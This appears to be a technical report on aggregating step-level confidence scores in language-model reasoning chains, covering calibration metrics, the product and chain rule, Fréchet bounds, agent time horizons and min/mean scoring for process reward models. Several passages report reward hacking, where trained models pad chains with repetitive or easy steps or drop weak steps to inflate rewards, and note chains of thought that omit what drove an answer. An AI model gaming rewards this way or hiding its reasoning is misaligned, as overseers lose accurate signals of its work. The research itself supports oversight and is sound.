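# Combining Step-Level Confidence in Multistep Model Reasoning

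## Reasoning chains, step confidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Many current models write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls these systems reasoning models and the written working the chain of thought. Language models also act as agents that plan, call tools such as a search engine or a database, read the results and pick the next action. A reasoning chain is the sequence of written steps, or of actions and observations, by which a model reaches an answer.

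A step confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance that a step is correct. An overseer, whether a person or another program, usually needs a chain-level estimate, which is the chance that the outcome of the whole chain is correct. An aggregation rule is a fixed formula that computes this estimate from the step confidences. The simplest rules multiply the step confidences or take the lowest one. Other proposals use belief functions, which represent ignorance separately from doubt; probabilistic argumentation, which weighs reasons for and against a claim; or a statistical model fitted to whole chains. An overseer can also skip the steps and ask for an end-to-end judgment, a single score for the chain or its answer. These methods can give very different results for the same chain because they make different assumptions about what the step confidences mean and how errors in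 one step relate to errors in the next.

People want a single confidence number because they have to make decisions about the run as a whole. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ask when people should trust an agent and when it should "defer, re-plan, ask, or stop". The easiest way to make each of these choices is to set a threshold on one number. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, kept only the responses whose confidence exceeded a preset threshold, and accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, improved by 39.5%. However, a single number doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), step-level scores helped models correct themselves, with a success rate up to 13.5% better than with feedback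 on the answer alone.

### What counts as a step

There is no agreed definition of a reasoning step. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers split the text at every blank line; *Reasoning Jury* itself splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. Splitting at blank lines takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it follows the layout of the text rather than its logic. A paragraph with two inferences counts as one step, and so does a bare restatement of the question.

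*StepWiser* (2025) instead divides the text by content. Its rules instruct a language model to keep lines that serve a single objective, such as setting up an equation, in one chunk and to start a new chunk when the focus shifts. *Reasoning Jury* objects to using a model to divide the text because the cuts change when the model repeats the job, and the model may alter the text while marking it up. Agent output is easier to divide, since an action and the observation it returns form a natural unit. The choice of cuts matters because an aggregation rule works on a list of scores, and dividing the same text differently produces a different list, often of a different length.

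The text may also be incomplete. Belkhiter and colleagues studied only open models because closed ones such as o3 and Claude 3.7 output only summaries of their reasoning. Anthropic likewise states in its developer documentation that users see a summary and never the raw chain. Even a full chain may not show how the model got its answer. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a model may write a plausible justification that omits a feature of the question that swayed its answer. The conclusion still holds if the premises are true and every written step follows, but an overseer who wants to know why the model gave that answer learns much less from those steps.

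### Where step confidences come from

There are four common sources, and they differ first of all in how much access to the model they require.

A model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). A sharply peaked distribution suggests more certainty than a flat one. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) turns these token probabilities into a step score with a method named DeepConf. At each position, the method averages the log-probabilities of the top few candidates and reverses the sign. The value is high when the distribution is peaked, because the candidates below the first then have tiny probabilities. The method then averages these values over the tokens in the step, divides by 8 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Although the score looks like a probability, nothing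 in the method ties it to the chance of being correct. A related method shows the model a question with a proposed answer and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Both methods need token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get. *STEP* (2026), a recent method of this family, works with open models but not with closed commercial interfaces, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading closed reasoning models generally withhold them.

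Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output. In one of the prompts they tested, Mei and colleagues asked the model to break the problem into steps and give a confidence for each. This adds very little computation, but the stated confidences tend to be high, round numbers.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples also needs only text, but much more of it. For a final answer, it is easy to run the model many times and take the share of runs that give the most common answer. Steps are harder because a second run may not contain the same step. Gani and colleagues therefore hold the question and all earlier steps fixed, sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and use the share consistent with the original step as the step confidence. This takes so much computation that they score at most 20 steps in a chain. Samples have to be compared by meaning rather than wording, since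 "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. This is difficult for actions because, as Lin and colleagues point out, different database queries may return the same result, and identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed in between. Agreement also measures only repeatability, so a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples gets a perfect score.

The remaining source is a separate model that scores the chain. A process reward model scores each step, usually from the problem and the steps so far. An outcome reward model scores the whole chain and is trained on whether final answers are correct.

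Confidence estimates vary with the method used. Gani and colleagues applied three estimators to chains from the model QwQ-32B on HLE, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The average confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by repeated sampling and 0.82 by a method that also draws on the model's internal activations. This last method scores each step by taking a weighted average of the step's own confidence and the previous step's score, so a rule that combines these scores counts the early steps more than once.

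### Three questions that a step score may answer

Suppose a model has to calculate the cost of turf for a 12 by 15 metre garden at £4 per square metre, and its second step is "12 × 15 = 170" when the correct product is 180. The model then completes the solution eight times from this point. In six completions, it uses the 170 and answers £680. In the other two, it rechecks and corrects the multiplication, and gives the right answer of £720.

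A scorer could reasonably give this step 0, 1 or 0.25, depending on what the score measures. If it measures whether the step itself is correct, the score is 0. If it measures whether the chain can still reach the right answer, the score is 1, because two of the eight runs did. If it measures how likely the chain is to reach the right answer, the score is about 0.25, estimated from the eight runs.

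The local step label records whether a step is right in itself, and the survival label records whether the chain can still succeed. The 0.25 is a forecast that can be checked only when the chain ends. The labels can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a step is locally right but the chain can no longer succeed. For example, an agent booking a trip may buy exactly the flight it meant to buy and leave too little money for any hotel. Lin and colleagues describe the choice between the two labels as a trade-off. An observer can often check the local label immediately, but the survival label depends on whether any successful continuation exists, which can't be determined from the step alone.

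Papers use the term "process reward model" with both meanings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the model's score as the probability that the step is correct, and notes in a footnote that others define it as the probability of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it the second way, as Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps so far). Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the term for models that judge the current step and call those that predict eventual success value models.

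Even the local reading is unclear after the first error. If the next line in the garden example is "170 × 4 = 680", the arithmetic is correct but the claim about the garden is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling prefixes, each of which is the chain from its beginning up to a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, it stays erroneous however it continues. Under this convention, the two runs that ended at £720 also count as erroneous, so it is better suited to finding the first mistake than to predicting the answer.

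Much of the confusion goes back to how researchers produce training labels. Human annotation is expensive, so many of them do what the garden example did and let a model complete the chain K times from a given step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

soft label = (number of completions with the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, otherwise 0

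The soft label estimates the forecast and the hard label estimates survival. Neither is a local label. *SCAN* (2025) stresses that both depend on the model that does the completing, since a stronger model can reach the correct answer from more flawed chains. The hard label is also imprecise. If the true chance of success from some step is 5%, eight independent completions will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power), and the hard label will wrongly mark the step as unrecoverable.

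Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects a process reward model. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by completions and once with a language model that judged each step, and trained a process reward model on each version. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the model trained on completion labels averaged 40.1 out of 100 and the one trained on the language model's labels averaged 46.5. A third model, trained on only 264,000 samples with human labels, averaged 56.5. When the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with scores of 65.9% for completion labels, 65.3% for the language model's labels and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if completion labels teach a model to predict answers rather than find mistakes.

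### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score, whatever it measures, is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of being correct, so that 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that occurs.

Take ten finished chains, of which six are correct, and three forecasters who score them.

| Forecaster | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
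|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 0.8 for five chains (four correct), 0.4 for the other five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 0.95 and 0.90 for the same two groups | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.71 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of scores, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. With one bin for each distinct score, the inflated forecaster has gaps of 0.15 and 0.50 in two bins of equal size, so its ECE is 0.325. The other two forecasters have no gap in any bin, so their ECE is 0.

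The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help an overseer who has time to check only three of the ten chains choose which ones. AUROC measures how well a forecaster ranks the chains. It is the chance that a correct chain scores above an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Six correct and four incorrect chains make 24 pairs. The two-level forecaster scores the correct chain higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, which gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The constant forecaster ties in every pair and gets 0.50, the same as guessing. The inflated forecaster also gets 0.71, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) states the general point that a transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking intact and changes the calibration.

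The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. It equals a base-rate term that no forecaster can change, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, minus a credit for separating easy from hard cases, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The constant forecaster gets no credit and no penalty, so its Brier score is 0.24. The two-level forecaster gets a credit of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.20. The inflated forecaster gets the same credit but a penalty of 0.136, so its score is 0.336, worse than the constant forecaster's.

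Inflation on this scale does occur. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) examined a widely used type of reward model, trained on 26 million pairwise comparisons of answers. The model's raw score, when mapped to the range from 0 to 1, predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. A forecaster who swapped the two-level scores, giving 0.4 to the better group and 0.8 to the worse, would have an ECE of 0.4 with two bins but exactly 0 with a single wide bin. AUROC can be high for a score that only tracks length, because long outputs tend to get lower total probabilities and, on many tasks, are also more often wrong. Most importantly, all of these measures compare a score with a label, and the label must match what the score is meant to predict. The 0.25 in the garden example may be an excellent forecast of whether the final answer is correct, but it is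 a bad estimate of the probability that "12 × 15 = 170" is true.

### A four-step example

A slightly longer version of the garden problem illustrates how the methods for combining step confidences compare. The model now reads the garden's dimensions off a plan, computes the area, subtracts the area of a pond whose outline it has to estimate, and multiplies the remaining area by the price of turf. The step confidences are as follows.

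| Step | Step confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the dimensions | 0.95 |
| 2. Compute the area | 0.90 |
| 3. Subtract the pond | 0.80 |
| 4. Multiply by the price | 0.95 |

Unless errors cancel out, the price is right only if all four steps are right. Each number is a local step confidence, the chance that the step is right in itself. The table does not show whether misreading the plan makes a bad estimate of the pond more likely. It also does not show whether the 0.80 comes from a long record of similar estimates, one in five of them wrong, or is a round number the model chose with little evidence.

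## Multiplying the step confidences

The simplest way to combine the four confidences in the garden example is to multiply them, which gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65. By this estimate, the price is wrong about one time in three, even though every step has a confidence of at least 0.80. The strongest argument for multiplying is that the result is exact under one interpretation of the step confidences.

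### Confidence given that the earlier steps are right

Suppose a model attempts the garden problem 1,000 times. It reads the dimensions correctly in 950 runs. It also computes the area correctly in 90% of those, which leaves 855. It gets the pond right in 80% of those, which leaves 684. It then multiplies correctly by the price in 95% of those, which leaves about 650. Each percentage applies only to the runs with no error so far.

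The general result is the chain rule of probability. Let A₁ be the event that step 1 is right, A₂ the event that step 2 is right, and so on, and let Pr(A₂ | A₁) be the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 is. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(A₁ and A₂) = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁)

Treating "A₁ and A₂" as a single event and applying the definition again brings in step 3, and one more application brings in step 4:

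Pr(all four right) = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × Pr(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × Pr(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃)

The steps do not have to be independent. A misread plan may ruin every later estimate of the pond, but runs with a misread plan are excluded before step 3 enters the calculation. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how a scorer treats steps after an error, such as correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

If the conditional confidences are correct, the product also doesn't depend on how the text is divided into steps. Suppose step 3 is split into estimating the pond's area, with confidence 0.85, and subtracting it, with confidence 0.94. The two confidences multiply to 0.80, so the chain-level estimate stays the same. Real scorers may not behave this way. A scorer that gives every chunk 0.95 regardless of its size produces 0.60 for a text split into ten chunks and 0.36 for the same text split into twenty.

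The conditional confidences in the formula are hard to obtain. A process reward model's input doesn't indicate whether the earlier steps are correct, though a prompt can supply the condition by instructing the scorer to assume that they are. Estimating the factors from labeled chains is limited by a shortage of data because, as Lin and colleagues point out, only chains that are still free of errors can be used to estimate the next factor. If 5% of the remaining chains fail at each step, about 77 out of 1,000 are left after 50 steps.

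Multiplying is wrong when each score estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, as scores from many process reward models do. If such a model gives 0.65 after each of the four steps, the last score is already an estimate for the whole chain. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.18, which counts the same uncertainty four times.

### Confidence in each step overall

A step confidence may instead mean the share of all runs in which the step is right, including runs that went wrong at an earlier step. This is the natural reading of a record such as "the model gets ponds right 80% of the time".

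In the example, 855 of the 1,000 runs are free of errors after two steps and 145 are not. Suppose the model gets the pond right in only 70 of those 145, perhaps because a misread scale also makes the pond's outline wrong. For the overall rate to be 80%, it must get the pond right in 730 of the 855 error-free runs. The conditional confidence is then 730/855, or 0.85, not 0.80. If the last step is also right in 95% of those 730 runs, the whole chain is right 69% of the time, while the product of the stated confidences is still 0.65.

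When steps succeed or fail independently, the overall and conditional confidences are equal, so the product is exact again. Otherwise, the overall confidences are not enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same fair coin toss. Each step succeeds on only one of the two outcomes, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the probability that both succeed is 0.5. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the probability is 0.

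One suggested fix is to give each step a survival label instead of a local one. This works when the steps need opposite results, because the chain always fails, so both labels are always 0 and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. But when both steps need heads, both labels are 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Each has probability 0.5, so the product is still 0.25, even though the chain succeeds half the time. The product is too low because a chain that survives step 2 has also survived step 1, so the probability for step 2 already includes the risk at step 1.

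For two steps, one additional number settles the matter. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall chances of success and ρ the correlation between the two outcomes. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is the chance that both happen minus p₁p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula in Lin and colleagues:

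Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a confidence of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.5, each standard deviation is 0.3, so the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. Step 2 then succeeds 95% of the time after a success at step 1 and 45% of the time after a failure. Even this strong dependence raises the estimate by less than five percentage points, although the effect can build up over a long chain.

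With three or more steps, correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine the chance that every step succeeds. In an example with two fair coins, step 1 succeeds if the first lands heads, step 2 if the second lands heads, and step 3 if the two coins match. Each step succeeds half the time, and any two of them are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.125. But whenever steps 1 and 2 succeed, the coins match and step 3 succeeds too, so the true chance that all three succeed is 0.25.

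### Limits without independence

Overall step confidences limit the chance that every step is right, however the steps depend on each other. The chance that at least one step is wrong is never more than the sum of each step's chance of being wrong. In the garden example, those chances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40, so the chance that all four steps are right is at least 0.60. It is also at most 0.80, because all four can't be right unless the pond step is, and that step has a confidence of 0.80.

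Both limits are attainable. In 1,000 runs, the model makes 50, 100, 200 and 50 errors at the four steps. If no run contains more than one error, the errors spoil 400 different runs and 600 are fully correct. If every error falls in one of the 200 runs with a wrong pond, 800 are fully correct. In general, for step confidences c₁ to cₙ,

max(0, 1 − sum of the doubts (1 − cᵢ)) ≤ Pr(all steps right) ≤ smallest cᵢ

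These limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and Lin and colleagues present the two-step case as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The product always lies between them, since independence is one of the possible arrangements. In the garden example, if the four confidences are correct, the product of 0.65 can be at most 0.05 too high, but it can be 0.15 too low. When products for short chains of confident steps are far too high, dependence can't be the main cause, and inflated step confidences are the likelier one.

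The limits become too wide to be useful as chains grow. For 100 steps at 0.99, the doubts add up to 1, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.99. An overseer who wants a narrower range has to assume or measure something about how the steps depend on each other.

The philosopher Ernest Adams used the same sum of doubts to study how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions. He defined the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its uncertainty is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.99, the lower bound on the conclusion's probability is 0.98 with two premises and falls to 0 with 100.

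Only the lower limit carries over to the conclusion. A valid argument with a false premise may still have a true conclusion, and a model that overstates both the lawn and the pond may get the right price by luck. So 0.80 is an upper limit on the chance that every step is right, but the final answer may be right more often.

### Systems that multiply

The chain rule applies exactly to a language model's token probabilities. The model gives each token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "180" gives the probability that the model writes "180" at that point. This product may be a useful sign of whether 180 is correct, but it is not the probability that 180 is correct. *CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses the product as the confidence of a step. Its method, Confidence Enhanced Reasoning, uses only the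 tokens in each step's intermediate answer, such as a number or a proper noun.

However, the method mainly combines the steps with a weighted average in which step 1 has weight 1, step 2 has weight 2, and so on. It uses this average as the chain's score in a weighted vote. The model produces ten chains for a question, and the method adds up the scores of the chains that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. For the garden example the average is 0.895, which is not an estimate of the chance that all four steps are right, because that chance can't exceed 0.80.

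Razghandi and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions sampled from each of five datasets. The largest gain was on MathQA, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the small open model OLMo-2-7B scored 59.4%, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative. On the easier GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.4 points over a plain majority vote. They also tried multiplying the confidences across steps and describe the results as comparable, but don't give separate figures. This is plausible because the task only requires ranking chains for the same question, and different rules will often rank them similarly.

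With Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying the probabilities of every token in the chain averaged 66.5% on the three mathematics collections, compared with 69.4% for the majority vote and 72.1% for Confidence Enhanced Reasoning. A chain can be worded in many ways, and the full product penalizes uncertainty about wording as heavily as uncertainty about numbers.

Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, multiply confidences across steps to decide which automatic judgments a person should check. Their system generated 300 questions and reference answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles and put the questions to a chatbot. A second language model then judged each reply as true, false or a non-answer by working through up to K smaller questions and giving a confidence for each. The system multiplied these confidences and sent the judgment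 to a human reviewer if the product fell below a threshold.

One question asked what coins a treasure contained. The reference answer described 2,584 silver coins minted between 1066 and 1068, but the chatbot said only that the coins were silver. The judge's confidence was 0.7 for the material and 0.5 and 0.3 for the two missing details. The product of these three values is 0.105, so the case went to review. The human annotators also disagreed about it.

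With K = 5, a threshold of 0.4 and gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the system caught over 90% of the wrong judgments while sending less than 30% of all cases to review. With gemini-1.5-pro, it caught about 60% and sent about 45% to review. Reviewing 45% of cases at random would catch about 45% of the errors, so for this judge the product was only a little better than random selection.

Dang and colleagues do not compare the product with other ways of combining the same confidences, so the experiment doesn't show how much multiplying contributes to the success. The product also falls as the judge asks more questions. Three confidences of 0.83 give 0.57, which passes the threshold, but five give 0.39, which doesn't. Dang and colleagues found that larger values of K led to more reviews and attribute this to the judge being more cautious, but multiplying more factors would have the same effect even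 if the judge were no more cautious.

The closest match to the theory is a method that trains a verifier to produce the conditional factors themselves. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call it Conditional Reward Modeling. For each step t, their verifier estimates h(t), the chance that the chain goes wrong at that step given that it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means entering a state from which the chain can no longer reach the right answer. The chain-level estimate is then

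S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

where T is the number of steps. With failure chances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, S is 0.65, as before. The same numbers also give the chance that the first failure comes at a particular step. For step 3 it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.17.

Training raises S when a chain ends in the right answer. When the answer is wrong, training lowers S and raises the estimated chance that the first failure came at the step marked in the data. In one test, the verifier had to choose the best of 128 solutions to problems from MATH500, a collection of competition mathematics. Its choices were correct 56.6% of the time when it had trained on all the marks. When it had trained on none, its accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128. A verifier that learns only from outcomes can fit the product of the step confidences to its training data while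 assigning low confidence to the wrong steps.

The gains over other reward models vary with the task. The best alternative scored 55.8% when choosing among 128 finished solutions, 0.8 points below Conditional Reward Modeling. The advantage was larger when the verifier guided the search step by step, keeping and extending the most promising partial solutions. With 100 samples and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Conditional Reward Modeling reached 63.0% on MATH500, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 41.0%, slightly below the best alternative's 41.3%.

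The team also used the verifier to train a model by reinforcement learning, with log(1 − h(t)) as the reward for each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step contributes its own term to the total reward. None of these terms can be positive, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps. With two other reward models, the trained model earned increasing reward by writing long, repetitive text while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen with the verifier's rewards. All these experiments test whether the product ranks chains well or makes a good training signal, but not whether chains with S = 0.65 are right 65% of the time.

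### A constant failure rate

If every step has the same chance λ of failing, given that all earlier steps succeeded, the chain rule becomes

Pr(all T steps right) = (1 − λ)ᵀ

If each step has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of success halves every 69 steps. This is why people often warn that long tasks require extremely reliable steps.

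Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, this horizon is its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

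The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, the constant-rate curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

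In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% that a constant rate would give, but it does worse on short tasks. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant rate.

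Ord had noted another explanation for such a curve in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half the tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and half have 10%. The average rate is 5.5% at the start. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average rate among the tasks it has not yet failed is about 1.5%. The rate appears to fall although it is constant within every task.

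Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve can't separate these explanations. If METR's fitted curve is not too steep, it can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or by a mixture with rising rates. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if all the tasks are equally hard, and 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Using such pairs, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall within a task. Failure rates appeared to rise for some of the strongest models, but in the newer of two data sets this result disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

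This analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they made up the whole task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had only 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the length increased from 48 to 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

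The constant-rate formula failed on these chains too. If every chain had its own constant failure rate, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than the square. The chain rule still holds, but its factors depend on the length of the task as well as on the step. A 99% success rate per step, measured on ten-step tasks, therefore doesn't justify predicting a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task.

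When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the failure rate returned to about the level of a short chain. The new prompt was shorter and no longer contained the model's earlier working, and the experiment can't show which of these changes lowered the failure rate. Either way, dividing a long chain at a verified intermediate result may both stop earlier errors from spreading and make the remaining steps more reliable.

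## Scoring a chain by its weakest, last or average step

An overseer can score a chain by its lowest step confidence, its last or the average, instead of multiplying them all. For the garden example, these rules give 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90, compared with 0.65 for the product. The table adds two chains of twenty steps, where the rules differ more.

| Rule | Garden example | Twenty steps at 0.95 | The same, but step 10 at 0.01 |
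|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Most experience with these rules comes from process reward models, which people often use to pick one of several solutions. The right rule depends on what the model's scores estimate, which depends on its training.

### Training a process reward model

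A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers then train it to predict a label y after each step, typically by minimizing the loss −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where r is the model's score. If 70% of the steps that the model can't distinguish have the label 1, the average loss on those steps is lowest at r = 0.7. The score therefore approaches the average label, whatever the label means.

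For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labelers marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Because the labels stop at the first error, a model trained on them learns to judge each step given that the earlier ones are correct. This is close to the conditional confidence that the chain rule requires. However, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current model rated highly, so the labeled solutions were not typical. The trained model also rated steps slightly too favorably.

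*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with a small model, LLemma-7B, which completed the solution eight times from each step. This produced hard labels for the steps of about 440,000 solutions. Each label records whether at least one of the eight completions succeeded, so a model trained on them estimates the chance of that happening. If a single completion succeeds 25% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90. Training on soft labels would give the same step a score of 0.25. As *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) points out, a step may also score highly because a stronger model could finish the solution, even if the model in use probably can't.

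Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also combined two sources, keeping only the solutions for which the completions and a language model acting as judge agreed on where the first error was. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original set, found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### The weakest step

Wang and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The usual argument for this rule is that the score doesn't fall merely because a chain is long. A solution that spells out every small calculation shouldn't score lower than one that skips them. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which they acknowledge creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

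The minimum avoids this bias only if the scores contain little noise. Suppose each correct step independently has a 2% chance of scoring below 0.5. The minimum would then fall below 0.5 for 18% of correct ten-step chains and 64% of correct fifty-step chains.

The philosopher John Pollock defended a similar rule for human reasoning. According to his weakest-link principle, a conclusion deduced from several premises is as well justified as the least justified premise. Pollock's example is an engineer who combines 100 independent pieces of information to calculate the size of a girder. If each has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.37. Engineers rely on such calculations to build bridges, which they could not do if they needed a high probability for the whole set. Pollock concluded that degrees of justification don't behave like probabilities.

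The objection is that many small doubts should add up. On average, one of the engineer's 100 pieces of information is false. The bridge may stand even though the doubts add up, because engineers add safety margins and one slightly wrong figure rarely matters. Pollock's principle concerns what a person may reasonably believe, whereas a chain-level estimate should match how often chains succeed. The objection is right for such estimates, because the minimum step confidence is only an upper limit on the chance that every step is correct.

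The case for the minimum is stronger in training, where a model can change its behavior to raise its score. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions without giving it the correct answers. A medical process reward model scored each step, and the lowest score became the reward. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. When the team used the mean instead, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell. A model can raise the mean, but not the minimum, by adding easy steps to a chain that contains a bad one.

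*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure from summing step rewards, in which the model learned to write only preliminary thinking and never solved the problem. Scoring a chain by its minimum step reward removes the reward for padding, but a model can still raise its score by leaving out its weakest step.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum may also penalize harmless detours. In the garden problem, the model might first estimate the area by counting squares on the plan, notice that the result is wrong, and then calculate it properly. If the abandoned attempt scores 0.10, the minimum is 0.10 however high the remaining steps score. The objection applies at least as much to the product, which can't exceed the minimum.

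Their alternative is a weighted average that favors early and high-scoring steps, divided by a factor that grows with the length of the chain. They report that it makes the model exploit the reward less during training. The score can't serve as a chain-level estimate, though, because a chain of four perfect steps scores only 0.52. Favoring high scores also makes a fatal step easier to miss.

Some detours cause no problem if the labels allow for them. The labeling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025) count a correct, logical step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for steps such as valid but poor suggestions. Under the minimum rule, their model picked a correct solution for 77.6% of 500 test problems when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.8% when they counted them as bad, a difference of one problem. But this experiment predates reasoning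 models, which often try an approach and abandon it. Such labels also don't help when the abandoned step contains a real mistake, as in the garden example.

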